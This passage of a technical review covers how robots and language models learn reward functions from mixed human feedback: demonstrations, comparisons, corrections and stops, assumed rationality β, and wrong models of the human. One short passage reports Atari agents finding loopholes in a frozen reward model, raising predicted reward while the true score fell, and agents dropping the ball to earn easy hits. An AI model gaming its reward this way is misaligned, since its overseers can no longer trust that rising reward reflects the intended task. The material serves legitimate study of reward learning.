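Baur and colleagues also changed the environments after learning the rewards. They made the robot's actions less reliable on two grids, altered the proportions of the pendulum, and increased gravity and wind for the spacecraft. They kept each learned reward fixed and trained a new policy on it in the changed environment.

On the grids and the pendulum, the full mix of feedback types lost less performance than single types or behaviour cloning. On LunarLander, behaviour cloning deteriorated badly, while the full mix and demonstrations alone both deteriorated less.

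### Corrupted feedback

A mixture of types could protect the robot if one type is unreliable. To test this, Baur and colleagues corrupted each type in turn on the grids and left the model's assumptions unchanged. For example, they generated comparisons with β = 0.01 while the model assumed 5, and demonstrations with β = 0.1 while the model assumed 10. They also added noise to the ratings and made the simulated people much slower to stop the robot than the model assumed.

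When comparisons, ratings or stops were corrupted, models trained on the full mix kept at least 90% of their normal performance. Models trained on the corrupted type alone did much worse, in one case keeping only 10%. Corrupted demonstrations, however, cut the full mix to between 38% and 50% of its normal performance on two of the grids, and corrupting all four types at once lowered performance by about as much. The standard errors reached 17 points, so small differences between these results mean little.

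Each grid had only one demonstration, so a single bad one among 385 pieces of feedback halved the score. The model may have given it too much weight, or it may have needed a good demonstration to do well. The experiments cover single types, pairs and the full mix, but not comparisons, ratings and stops together without a demonstration. Testing that combination would show whether a bad demonstration is worse than none.

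### Does MAVRL remove manual weighting?

Methods that add up separate losses for each type of feedback usually need someone to choose how much weight each loss gets. Baur and colleagues say that MAVRL removes this choice because the likelihoods determine each type's influence.

The likelihoods do set the balance, but the assumed values of β partly determine the likelihoods. Suppose a person in the rug example prefers L to S in a comparison, then takes the robot straight over the rug (S) in a demonstration. The comparison favours A over B and the demonstration favours B over A. With equal priors, the log-odds are

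log [P(A) / P(B)] = 2β_comparison − 2β_demonstration

The two coefficients act as weights. If β is 1 for the comparison, the posterior depends on the assumed β for the demonstration as follows.

| β for the demonstration | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.464 | 0.171 | 0.365 |
| 1 | 0.377 | 0.377 | 0.247 |
| 2 | 0.112 | 0.827 | 0.061 |

The same two pieces of feedback can lead the robot to infer either that the person probably cares about the rug or that they almost certainly want speed. Ghosal and colleagues prove a related result for a single type of feedback. If the person makes a mistake, the likelihood of the true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β rises.

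Baur and colleagues reply that β and the other noise settings describe the person giving the feedback. A designer can base them on established models of human feedback or infer them along with the reward. The remaining settings, λ_KL and λ_TD, control training. Baur and colleagues tune these by standard model selection and report stable performance over a broad range of values.

The reply is persuasive for β in principle, because a designer can check β against how people behave, which isn't possible for an arbitrary weight on a loss. Ghosal and colleagues, for example, told people to pursue each of four known reward functions, asked for feedback five times on each, and found the β that made that feedback most likely. But in MAVRL's grid experiments, the β assumed for comparisons and demonstrations was the one used to generate the feedback, except where the researchers deliberately corrupted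 it. Bajgar and colleagues leave inferring β to future work, even for demonstrations alone.

The reply is weaker for λ_TD, because this setting helps determine how much demonstrations and stops, two of the four types, influence the learned reward. Both directly train only the Q-network, so they can affect the reward only through the consistency term. If λ_TD were zero, they would have no effect on the reward, while comparisons and ratings would still count in full. Baur and colleagues acknowledge that demonstrations and stops need a non-zero λ_TD, and their search considered values from 0.001 to 2.

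Averaging log-likelihoods within each feedback type introduces another weight. The product rule sums the log-likelihoods of all the feedback, so 64 comparisons contribute 64 terms and one demonstration contributes one. MAVRL's printed objective averages within each type instead, which gives the one demonstration the same total weight as all 64 comparisons. This may partly explain why one bad demonstration did so much damage, although the equal-budget search also had an importance-weighting option that might change the balance.

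In the equal-budget experiment, the search picked the settings whose policies earned the highest return under the true reward. A designer who doesn't know the true reward can't do this. They could choose λ_TD by how well the model predicts held-out feedback, but they would then have to decide how much to weight errors on comparisons relative to errors on demonstrations.

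## Simpler ways to combine feedback types in training

A designer can learn from several types of feedback without computing or approximating a posterior. Many systems start training with demonstrations and then refine the result with comparisons. Others convert all the feedback into comparisons, or train a separate reward model on each type and average the outputs. These shortcuts are easier to run than methods like MAVRL, but each discards some of the evidence.

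### Starting from demonstrations in Atari games

Christiano and colleagues' 2017 system learned Atari games from comparisons alone, starting from random play. In some games random play almost never achieves anything, so people have nothing useful to compare. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) addressed this by adding demonstrations from an expert game tester. The method first trains a policy to imitate the demonstrations. An annotator compares clips of that policy's play, and training then continues much as in the 2017 system, with the policy and the reward model learning side by side.

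In the basic version, the demonstrations train only the policy. An extra loss keeps the Q-values of the expert's actions above those of other actions throughout training. The reward model learns from comparisons alone, although the demonstrations influence which clips the annotator sees.

The researchers tested nine games with 1,133 to 6,800 comparisons. In most experiments, a program answered the comparisons according to the game's true score. About 1,000 comparisons were enough to beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. Demonstrations mattered most in games that require a lot of exploration. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the agent made no progress with comparisons alone. In Qbert, it did better with demonstrations and about 1,100 comparisons than with 6,800 comparisons alone. Even a fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single playthrough, made a significant difference.

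Ibarz and colleagues estimate that demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. At their rate of 750 answers an hour, 6,800 comparisons take about nine hours. The agents still scored far below the expert in the hardest games, with about 3,000 points in Montezuma's Revenge compared with the expert's average of 33,220.

Demonstrations hurt performance in Enduro, where the expert averaged 641 points and an agent trained only on comparisons reached about 1,600. Gradually removing the imitation loss helped in Enduro but lowered scores in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The right setting for this loss therefore depends on how good the demonstrations are, which a designer without access to the true score may not know.

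Ibarz and colleagues also tried using the demonstrations to train the reward model. They paired clips from the newly trained imitator with clips from the expert and automatically labelled the expert's clip as better. This added 1,000 labelled pairs to the first 500 comparisons without extra human work. Results improved in Private Eye, Hero and Montezuma's Revenge but worsened in Breakout, where the expert never used the strong strategy of tunnelling behind the wall.

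In some runs, people answered the comparisons instead of the program. The results were similar in most games but clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. In Breakout and Pong, the annotators cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes dropped the ball to get an easy hit on the restart.

The researchers also had to keep collecting comparisons during training. When they froze a finished reward model and trained a new agent on it, the agent found loopholes in the model in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Its predicted reward rose while its true score fell sharply. With fresh comparisons, annotators could mark such behaviour as bad soon after it appeared.

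### Demonstrations as a rough prior

Demonstrations can also provide a starting belief about the reward function. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, introduced a method of this kind for robots, called DemPref. Erdem Bıyık and colleagues developed it further in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*. The reward is a weighted sum of known features, w · Φ(τ). After a demonstration τ_d, the robot's belief about the weights is

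b(w) ∝ P(w) exp(β w · Φ(τ_d))

The robot then asks comparison questions and updates this belief after each answer. It chooses questions by information gain and stops when no question would provide enough information on average to justify asking it.

The formula for the starting belief uses only the numerator of the choice rule and omits the denominator, a sum over every possible trajectory that takes a lot of compute. That sum depends on the reward function, so omitting it can change the posterior.

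In the rug example, the long way round (L) reaches the goal and takes no steps on the rug. The shortened formula gives exp(w_goal) for a demonstration of L with β = 1, so the weight on rug steps has no effect.

| Formula for a demonstration of L | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full choice rule | 0.559 | 0.076 | 0.366 |
| Top half only | 0.787 | 0.107 | 0.107 |
| Top half only, with each feature measured from its average | 0.574 | 0.078 | 0.348 |

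Using the numerator alone makes B (reach the goal fast) and C (spare the rug, whether or not the person reaches the goal) equally likely, although a person in a hurry would rarely take the long route. The full rule accounts for the faster routes the person didn't take, because the sum in the denominator includes them.

Subtracting each feature's average over the four trajectories nearly corrects the result. The shortcut can therefore work well, but its accuracy depends on how the designer scales the features. With features centred this way, it is also more accurate when β is small. β was 0.02 for demonstrations in most of the DemPref experiments.

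In simulation, one demonstration saved many questions. The table shows how many comparisons the robot needed to learn the weights equally well.

| Task | With one demonstration | Without demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Driving on a highway | 10 | 30 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 10 | 35 |
| Reaching with a robot arm | 10 | 20 |

On the robot-arm task, three demonstrations led to slower learning than one, though still faster than none. Bıyık and colleagues explain that good demonstrations are harder to produce on this task, and that several poor ones can lead the robot to assign high probability to the wrong weights.

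Fifteen people then trained a real robot arm in two ways, once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. They rated the robot better at the task when it had learned from both types of feedback. Many of them struggled to steer the arm, which put the demonstration-only method at a disadvantage. The robot trained only on demonstrations often did not try to reach the goal. It had sometimes learned to put too much weight on avoiding an obstacle, which was closer in one test layout than in training.

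Bıyık and colleagues also offer a proof that collecting demonstrations first is at least as informative as collecting them last. A robot that has already seen a demonstration can choose better questions, although the order doesn't affect how it interprets a fixed set of feedback. The argument is sound for a single question. For several, they assume that picking the best next question each time produces the best sequence, which isn't always true. In simulations, putting demonstrations first gave a small but consistent benefit.

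### The same stages in language models

The usual pipeline for language models, as in InstructGPT, has the same shape as the Atari system, with fine-tuning on examples first and comparisons afterwards. The examples again train the policy and not the reward model. They affect the reinforcement learning stage because it starts from the fine-tuned model, π_SFT, and penalises departures from it:

maximise average r̂(τ) − λ KL(π ‖ π_SFT)

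Here λ is the weight on the penalty. The policy that maximises this objective is

π(τ) ∝ π_SFT(τ) exp(r̂(τ) / λ)

The fine-tuned model therefore acts as a prior over responses, whereas demonstrations in DemPref provide a prior over reward functions. With λ = 1, a response that the fine-tuned model generates a hundred times less often than another needs a reward 4.6 points higher to become equally likely.

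This pipeline often beats fine-tuning alone. Zeng and colleagues suggest this is because the reward model can generalise to unlabelled responses and because the language model trains on its own outputs.

But the pipeline can waste evidence. If good comparisons are scarce, the reward model will be poor even when thousands of example responses contain the missing information. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, propose fitting a single reward model to both types of feedback. It maximises

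w₁ × average log π_r(demonstration) + average log P(comparison | r)

Here π_r is the policy that maximizes the reward function r minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The second term is the usual Bradley–Terry log-likelihood. Setting w₁ to 0 leaves the comparisons as the only evidence about the reward, as in the standard pipeline.

This objective is close to Jeon and colleagues' rule of multiplying likelihoods. If there are 1,000 demonstrations and 10,000 comparisons, setting w₁ to 0.1 gives each piece of feedback the same weight, as in the product. Any other value gives more weight to each piece of one type. Optimising the objective takes extra computation because the best policy changes whenever the reward model does, so the algorithm alternates between updating the policy and updating the reward model.

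Li and colleagues report large improvements over existing methods on language models and simulated robots, especially when one type of data is scarcer or worse than the other.

### Combining the training losses

Other methods merge the stages without learning a shared reward function. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes methods that add a weighted fine-tuning loss to the preference loss, which trains the model to imitate the preferred response. They do this for every comparison, even when both responses were poor.

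*SRFT* (2025) adds the fine-tuning loss to the reinforcement learning loss when training models to reason. In a preliminary experiment, this was more efficient than fine-tuning first and then using reinforcement learning. The paper offers two explanations. Examples written by other models are not always the best solutions, so fine-tuning on them in a separate stage can point the model in the wrong direction. Reinforcement learning can then make the model forget some of what it learned from them.

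*Thomson* (2026), which describes the further training of existing frontier models, found that plain fine-tuning quickly damaged general abilities, even with a broad data mixture that included general examples. Its developers replaced the separate fine-tuning stage with DPO, which was more resistant to forgetting, and added a supervised loss where a task required particular instructions or formats. They still ran reinforcement learning afterwards, so they merged only part of the pipeline.

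Adding the losses can help a model keep what it learned by imitation. However, the imitation loss only makes the demonstrated text more likely, whereas a shared reward function learned from the demonstrations can also score other responses.

### Turning everything into comparisons

Mehta and Losey convert each demonstration or correction into comparisons with slightly altered versions of it. They assume that a person who moved a robot arm along one path preferred that path to nearby ones. A neural network can then learn the reward from all the feedback with the Bradley–Terry loss, without summing over every trajectory.

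The robot makes each altered path by adding smooth random noise:

τ′ = τ + Mε

Here ε contains a random number for each time step, and the matrix M spreads the noise along the path so that the arm doesn't jerk. The loss for demonstrations is

loss_D = − Σ average of log σ(r̂(τ_d) − r̂(τ_d′))

where the average is over the altered versions of each demonstration. A correction covers only part of the path. Its loss compares the person's version, τ_c, with both the robot's original segment, τ_r, and altered versions of the correction:

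loss_C = − Σ [log σ(r̂(τ_c) − r̂(τ_r)) + average of log σ(r̂(τ_c) − r̂(τ_c′))]

The first part assumes only that the correction is an improvement, while the second also assumes that it is better than similar corrections the person could have made.

Ordinary comparisons use their usual loss, and the robot minimises the sum of all three losses. It trains three networks and averages their scores. A designer can adjust the balance between feedback types by changing how many comparisons each generates. Mehta and Losey gave the types equal importance.

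The robot turns the learned reward into a path with a trajectory optimiser instead of reinforcement learning. It can therefore retrain and replan after each piece of feedback without trying out movements near a person.

### Choosing what to compare a demonstration with

The robot can learn from small changes to a path that the path is better than its immediate neighbours, but not why the person didn't take a completely different route. The table shows what the robot learns from a demonstration of L in the rug example, depending on which trajectory it uses as the worse option.

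| L compared with | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every trajectory, using the full choice rule | 0.559 | 0.076 | 0.366 |
| An altered L that still misses the rug | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| An altered L that clips the corner (M) | 0.422 | 0.155 | 0.422 |
| The short path over the rug (S) | 0.468 | 0.063 | 0.468 |
| Halting (H) | 0.468 | 0.266 | 0.266 |

If the noise is small, the altered path also reaches the goal without touching the rug, so the robot learns nothing about either from the demonstration. With larger noise, the robot can learn that the person wants to avoid the rug, but it can't learn whether the goal matters as long as every altered path reaches it. Comparing L with halting provides evidence about the goal but none about the rug, so B and C remain tied.

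Other methods compare demonstrations with different alternatives. Zeng and colleagues use the language model's own responses, which targets the mistakes the model currently makes. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Yannick Metz and colleagues use random behaviour, which worked better in their tests than other imperfect trajectories. A robot moving randomly would rarely reach the goal across the room, so comparing a demonstration with random behaviour would be more like comparing it with halting than with the short path.

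Another option is to use real failures. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) learns a reward from patient data. It pairs every trajectory in a positive set (expert trajectories and those of stable patients) with every trajectory in a negative set (those of patients who went into shock), then minimises a weighted Bradley–Terry loss.

These alternatives are more realistic than random noise, but nobody chose between the two patients' trajectories. A patient who went into shock may have been sicker from the start. The reward model could then learn to penalise the treatments that very ill patients receive, even if those treatments helped them.

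### Tests on robot arms

Mehta and Losey first tested their method with 15 simulated people who taught a robot arm to carry coffee. The robot had to stay close to the table in one task and avoid passing over a laptop in the other. Every method received six pieces of feedback. Two demonstrations, two corrections and two comparisons led to significantly lower regret than six pieces of one type or three each of two types.

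Because the total amount of feedback was fixed, this is stronger evidence for mixing types than an experiment that adds more feedback, but timing may have affected the results. The robot received all its demonstrations before updating its reward model, but it updated after each correction, so later corrections could address its remaining mistakes. Mehta and Losey say this is why corrections alone worked well.

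The full mix of feedback types did about as well as a Bayesian method based on Jeon and colleagues' formalism, even though the Bayesian method was given the relevant features in advance. The difference was not significant (p = 0.548), but a test with 15 simulated people can miss a modest difference.

They then asked 15 real people to each teach one of three tasks, with five people per task. The tasks were carrying a cup close to the table, keeping the arm away from the user, and scooping with a cup and then pouring. Each person taught their task with four methods, giving six pieces of feedback to each method.

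| Method | Feedback | Regret compared with Mehta and Losey's method |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Six demonstrations | Significantly higher on one task of three |
| Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning | Six demonstrations | Significantly higher on all three |
| A version of Ibarz and colleagues' method | Two demonstrations, four comparisons | Significantly higher on all three |

Participants rated Mehta and Losey's robot as a better learner than the other three. They preferred this method to the two that used reinforcement learning, but their preference for it over behaviour cloning was not significant (p = 0.353). They did not find it easier to use, nor did they like giving different types of feedback more. Waiting time may have influenced their preferences, since the two reinforcement learning methods took more than 15 minutes on average and the other two took about 10. Six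 pieces of feedback is also very few for a method designed for thousands of comparisons.

In another simulation, 500 simulated people each gave one demonstration and answered ten comparisons. DemPref did better than Mehta and Losey's method when it was given all three relevant features in advance. When one feature was missing, DemPref did worse than their method, and its performance fell with more comparisons because it treated answers about the missing feature as evidence about the other two.

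A test with demonstrations and corrections showed a similar pattern. Methods given all the relevant features matched or beat the neural network after 20 pieces of feedback. When no features were provided, the network beat them on all three tasks. A short list of features makes it much easier to learn from little feedback, but only if the list is complete.

### Averaging separate reward models

Training a separate reward model on each type of feedback avoids the need for a shared likelihood or loss. The designer simply averages the models' predictions. Metz and colleagues tested this with six types of simulated feedback:

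- Ratings from 1 to 10.
- Comparisons between two segments of behaviour.
- Demonstrations by an expert policy.
- Corrections, in which an expert policy improves on a segment.
- Descriptions, which give the average reward of a group of similar states and actions.
- Comparisons between two such groups.

They used ten environments: six in which simulated bodies learn to move, one robot-arm task and three driving tasks. Each dataset contained 10,000 segments of up to 50 steps, or 10,000 groups for descriptions. They trained reward models on ratings and descriptions by regression, and on the other feedback types with the Bradley–Terry loss.

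Descriptions and comparisons between groups generally produced the best policies. However, each description contained an average of the true reward, and a person couldn't give such a precise value. Demonstrations did best on Swimmer, a simulated swimming body. Ordinary comparisons had no general advantage over the other feedback types.

The averaged model matched the best single feedback type on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, but did no better than the average single type on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker.

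Averaging goes wrong when a model has to score behaviour that its feedback didn't cover. Suppose one model has learned from comparisons of S, M and L, and another from demonstrations of L.

| Reward model | S | M | L | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on comparisons | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Trained on demonstrations | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Average | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 |

None of the comparisons included halting, so the comparison model's score of 5 for H is arbitrary. It is still high enough to make the robot halt, although neither type of feedback favours halting. A single model trained on both types would have to score L above H to fit the demonstrations, which is consistent with the comparisons.

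Metz and colleagues tried to reduce such errors by giving less weight to a model's prediction when its estimated uncertainty was high. This helps only if the estimates are higher for less reliable predictions, and they suspect that theirs were poorly calibrated.

Leaving out a weak feedback type may work better than averaging the models for all types. In a preliminary experiment on an older version of HalfCheetah, the researchers rescaled each model's rewards before averaging them. Every pair that excluded corrections performed better than either of its models alone, while adding corrections to larger combinations lowered performance. Each result came from only four runs, and the researchers knew from the true reward that corrections were the weakest type. A designer with only human feedback would need another way to decide which model to leave out.

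### Accurate rewards and good policies

In Metz and colleagues' experiments, a reward model's accuracy only weakly predicted the performance of the policy trained on it, so accuracy may be a poor way to choose between reward models. They measured accuracy as the correlation between the learned reward and the true reward on a separate set of data.

On Humanoid, a simulated human body, some policies performed almost as well as the expert even though the learned rewards correlated weakly with the true reward. This pattern was especially clear for demonstrations. On Ant, a four-legged body, the correlation was high, but the policies were much worse than those trained on the true reward. Adding moderate noise to the feedback sometimes made the learned reward less accurate but the resulting policy better, particularly for corrections.

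One reason is that very different reward functions can favour the same behaviour. A model that has only learned to distinguish expert movement from random movement may give scores far from the true ones but still guide a policy towards expert movement. A second reason is that the test data came from the same source as the training data. A policy trained to maximise the learned reward can reach states that neither dataset covers, where a model that looked accurate on the test data may give high scores to bad behaviour. A designer therefore needs to train a policy on a reward model and check the policy's behaviour before relying on the model.

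## When the assumed model of the human is wrong

Every likelihood depends on a model of how people choose. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that if this model is wrong, a robot may infer a worse reward function than a designer could have written by hand.

### Assuming too few mistakes

Suppose a person wants the robot to reach the goal and spare the rug (candidate A), but slips while steering and demonstrates the short path over the rug (S). With equal priors, how much this slip misleads the robot depends on the β it assumes. The table compares the slip with a correct demonstration of the long way round (L).

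| Assumed β | Probability of A after L | Probability of A after S |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.0025 |

Raising β from 1 to 3 adds 10 percentage points to the probability of A if the demonstration was correct, but divides that probability by about 45 if the demonstration was a mistake. Nearly all the lost probability goes to B, the candidate that values speed. A second demonstration, this time of L, would make A and B equally probable again at any β. But with only a few demonstrations, one mistaken demonstration can change which candidate is most probable, and a high β makes the robot nearly certain of that candidate. In Baur and colleagues' tests of MAVRL, one corrupted demonstration halved the score on some grids.

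Ghosal and colleagues offer three propositions about the assumed β:

- If the person makes no mistakes, the true reward function is a maximum-likelihood estimate at any finite β, meaning that no other reward function makes the feedback more likely.
- The robot becomes more confident as β rises.
- If the person picks an inferior option, the likelihood of the true reward function falls exponentially as β rises.

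The third proposition is sound. Under A, the short path is two points worse than the long one, so the likelihood of demonstrating it can't exceed exp(−2β). At β = 3 this limit is 0.0025, and the actual likelihood is 0.0024.

The first proposition is not true in general. Its proof maximises the numerator of the choice rule and ignores the denominator, which also depends on the reward function. Suppose a person's reward function is C (spare the rug, goal irrelevant) and they demonstrate L, which ties with halting as the best option under C. At β = 1, the likelihood of L is 0.40 under C but 0.61 under A, so the maximum-likelihood estimate is A.

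The proof of the second proposition covers only the extremes, where β is zero or approaches infinity. Between them, confidence can fall as β rises. If two candidate reward functions agree on the best option but one favours it by a wider margin, a moderate β distinguishes them but a very high β does not.

Ghosal and colleagues advise erring on the side of a low β. They draw this advice from the propositions, but their simulations support it better. The simulations used small grids of coloured tiles and compared an assumed β of 1 with the true value. The robot lost much more reward when the simulated people were less reliable than it assumed. When they were more reliable, its behaviour was barely worse, although its estimates of the reward for each colour were less accurate.

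### Measuring β

When people give feedback on a known reward function, the best estimate of β is

β̂ = argmax Σ log P(c | r_known, C, β)

If the choice set stays the same, the estimated β is the value at which the choice rule predicts the average reward the person achieved. In the rug example, someone who is told to follow A and averages 1.45 points has an estimated β of 1. If they make no mistakes during calibration, the estimate is infinite, so the designer needs an upper limit or a prior.

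When Ghosal and colleagues simulated people who followed the Boltzmann rule, 20 responses were enough to estimate β with an average error of 0.05 to 0.06, and the robot performed about as well as one given the true value.

They then tested the method on seven people, who each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. The screen showed how much each colour was worth. They deliberately made demonstrations difficult by running the game at six steps a second and having the agent keep sliding whenever the person pressed nothing. Comparisons had no time limit, and the screen showed how long each trajectory spent on each colour. The researchers estimated β from four of the reward functions and used it to infer the fifth, repeating this so that each reward function was inferred once.

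| Feedback used | Difference between a fitted β and β = 1 |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Fitted β better (p = 0.02) |
| Comparisons | Not significant (p = 0.34) |
| Whichever type the robot chose to request | Fitted β better (p = 0.0001) |

People made few mistakes on the comparisons, so β mattered less for them. The 35 trials came from only seven people, and the demonstration interface was designed to cause errors. The study therefore shows that measuring β helps when one feedback type is much harder to give than another, but not how often feedback types differ that much in practice.

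Ghosal and colleagues also acknowledge that it may be hard to get people to adopt a given reward function outside a simple game. They suggest instead estimating β from feedback on an unknown reward function by averaging over the candidate functions.

Recent work still rarely measures β separately for each type of feedback. Larian and colleagues use a single β in the likelihoods of demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and stops. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* simulates several noise levels and calls for human studies to find realistic values for each type.

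In a study from *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, eight people often gave different grades to trajectories with similar returns, whereas a simulated grader would have graded them consistently. However, policies trained on the human grades did only slightly worse than those trained on simulated ones.

### What to ask an unreliable person

The person's reliability also affects which type of feedback is most informative. The table shows the expected information gain in the rug example, with equal priors and the same β for both types.

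| β | Demonstration | Comparison of S with L |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.03 bits | 0.04 bits |
| 1 | 0.37 bits | 0.43 bits |
| 3 | 1.05 bits | 0.89 bits |

A demonstrator can choose any trajectory, and many choices reveal little about which candidate reward is right. Clipping the corner (M), for example, is equally likely under A and B. An unreliable person often makes such choices. A comparison rules them out because the robot can offer only the two trajectories that best separate the candidates. Ghosal and colleagues found the same reversal on their grids, which undermines the common rule of starting with demonstrations and refining with comparisons.

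A wrong β can therefore make the robot ask the wrong question and misinterpret the answer. Ghosal and colleagues separated these effects by correcting β for one step at a time. When comparisons were far more reliable than demonstrations (β of 10 and 0.1) and the robot assumed 1 for both, the β used to choose questions made a large difference. When the robot assumed 10 for every feedback type and the true values were between 0.1 and 1, with demonstrations the most reliable, the β used to interpret answers mattered more.

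### Options the person never considered

The robot can also be wrong about which options the person was choosing from. Freedman and colleagues sorted these errors by how the robot's assumed choice set overlaps with the person's real one and by whether the best option is in both. They simulated faultless demonstrators on four grids with lava, drew the choice sets at random, and ran 24 trials for each kind of error.

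They measured regret against a robot that knew the real choice set. A negative value means that the error helped.

| Robot's assumed choice set | Where the best option is | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Only some of the person's options | In both sets | 0.04 |
| All of the person's options, plus others | In both sets | −0.04 |
| Some of the person's options, plus others | In both sets | −0.001 |
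| All of the person's options, plus others | Only in the robot's set | 0.228 |
| Some of the person's options, plus others | Only in the robot's set | 2.059 |

The first three errors were harmless on average, because the person still demonstrated the best option. Leaving out options made the robot overconfident, and adding options made it underconfident. Swapping the two choice sets turns the error in the first row into the error in the second, and vice versa, and reverses the sign of the regret. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected regret is zero if each pair of sets is as likely as its swap and the person would make the same choice from either set, though individual cases can still go badly.

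The last error is the most dangerous, because the person's choice can be the worst option in the robot's set. Suppose someone with A in mind knows only the short path and a zigzag that crosses the rug twice, and demonstrates the short path. The short path beats the zigzag by two points under every candidate, so the choice gives no evidence about which one is true. But if the robot assumes the options were S, M and L, the person seems to have picked the worst path for the rug. With β = 1, the robot's probability for B rises from 0.33 to 0.79.

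Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large choice set, which makes the mildest errors more likely and the worst ones less likely. This doesn't help much in the rug example. Adding the zigzag to the robot's set lowers the probability of B only to 0.77, because the robot still believes that the person rejected the long way round.

The paper's example of a realistic bias shows the same weakness. People may take the word "goal" to mean that a path must end there. In a fifth grid, the simulated person considered only such paths, and so demonstrated a long one that touched lava. The robot's choice set also contained a path that avoided the lava and never reached the goal. The robot inferred that the person had rejected this path, and its regret was 0.666. The error came from including an option that the person had ruled out before choosing, so a larger choice set would not have fixed it.

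The most severe category also had a standard deviation of 6.4, so a few extreme cases account for much of its average. The median regret was zero for every kind of error. The experiments covered only demonstrations, but the problem also affects corrections. For example, a robot may wrongly assume that someone who moved it from S to M could have moved it to L.

### The choice of feedback type as evidence

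Multiplying likelihoods assumes that the pieces of feedback are independent. This is reasonable when the robot decides what to ask for, but less so when the person can choose between, say, correcting the robot and switching it off, because that choice also depends on what they want. Independence can also fail if a person's standard of approval shifts with the robot's past behaviour.

Jeon and colleagues model the person as making two choices. The first is between types of feedback, and the second is between the options within that type. The probability of choosing type i is

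P(type i | r) = exp(β₀ Rᵢ) / Σ exp(β₀ Rⱼ)

where Rᵢ is the average reward of the trajectories that would result if the person used type i, and the sum runs over the available types. The coefficient β₀ measures how well the person chooses between types. The likelihood of the feedback is then

P(feedback | r) = P(type | r) × P(feedback | r, type)

Suppose the robot is about to take the short path over the rug. The person could correct it to the corner or the long way round, but switches it off instead. In the calculation below, both types also include the option of doing nothing, and β and β₀ are both 1.

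| Candidate | Posterior ignoring the choice of type | Posterior including it |
|---|---|---|
| A: reach the goal and spare the rug | 0.333 | 0.136 |
| B: reach the goal fast | 0.079 | 0.103 |
| C: spare the rug, goal irrelevant | 0.587 | 0.761 |

Under A, correcting the robot is worth 1.58 points on average and using the off switch is worth 0, so someone who cared about the goal would usually have corrected the robot. Using the switch instead therefore lowers the probability of A. But if the person was standing by the switch and couldn't reach the robot's arm, this inference has no basis, and the middle column is the right one.

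Jeon and colleagues tested this model in a simulation where a robot crosses a grid to reach a goal and has to avoid lava. In one layout every correction led through lava, so switching the robot off was the better choice. A robot that considered the unused corrections became more certain that lava was bad. In the other layout a correction was better, and the person's decision not to switch the robot off was evidence that the goal mattered. In both layouts, the robot that considered the unused option had lower regret in new environments than one that ignored the choice of feedback type, and its advantage grew with β₀.

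Jeon and colleagues then gave the robot the wrong β₀. When the person chose the feedback type at random (β₀ = 0) but the robot assumed a deliberate choice, its beliefs moved far from the correct posterior and its expected regret was high. When the true β₀ was 2.5 or more, misjudging its exact value changed the beliefs very little. They therefore recommend ignoring the choice of type when people seem to choose poorly. Their simulations did not test how deliberately real people choose, and someone in a hurry may use whatever is closest.

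### Mistakes that follow a pattern

The Boltzmann rule treats mistakes as random, but people's mistakes often follow a pattern. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Most judged it more probable that she was a bank teller and a feminist than that she was a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. A shared error like this doesn't cancel out as more people answer, as random errors tend to.

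Short-sighted planning causes a similar problem. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a person in a grid who plans at most four steps ahead. They take a small reward nearby because they don't see a larger one further away. A robot that assumes Boltzmann-rational choice infers that the nearby reward can't be much smaller than the distant one.

In the paper's simulations, wrongly assuming Boltzmann-rational choice harmed reward inference far more than the person's irrationality itself did. When the robot had an exact model of that irrationality, some kinds of irrationality even made the reward easier to infer.

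To follow the rule exactly, a person must also know the exact value of every action. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that people with limited knowledge do not, and studies people who are still learning a task. If a model assumes only that the learner's performance approaches the best possible, their behaviour may reveal which actions they prefer but not how they value the others. Assuming Boltzmann-rational choice is unrealistic, but its precise link between values and choices makes it possible to bound the error in the inferred reward, according to how often the learner visits each state.

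Replacing the assumed model of the human with a model of specific biases is also risky. Psychologists often fit people's choices with a learning model that has separate learning rates for good and bad news, and find that people learn more from good news. *Bias or Optimality?* (2025) fits the same model to choices generated by an ideal Bayesian learner and finds the same apparent bias. A designer who builds this bias into the robot's model of the human could therefore correct for a flaw that people do not have.

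### How much a fitted β can absorb

Defenders of the Boltzmann rule can reply that it doesn't have to describe people's reasoning. If a bias makes someone's choices less closely related to reward, a lower β tells the robot to trust them less. Ghosal and colleagues tested this with simulated demonstrators who had one of three biases:

- Myopia, or giving too little weight to later rewards.
- Extremal bias, or judging an experience by its most intense moment.
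- Optimism, or overestimating the chance of good outcomes (the tests also covered its opposite, pessimism).

Fitting β gave lower regret than setting β = 1 for myopia and extremal bias, though modeling the exact bias often did much better. For people with both biases, the average regret was 0.37 with β = 1, 0.11 with a fitted β and 0.05 with the exact model. The standard errors were around 0.1, so the difference between the last two may be noise.

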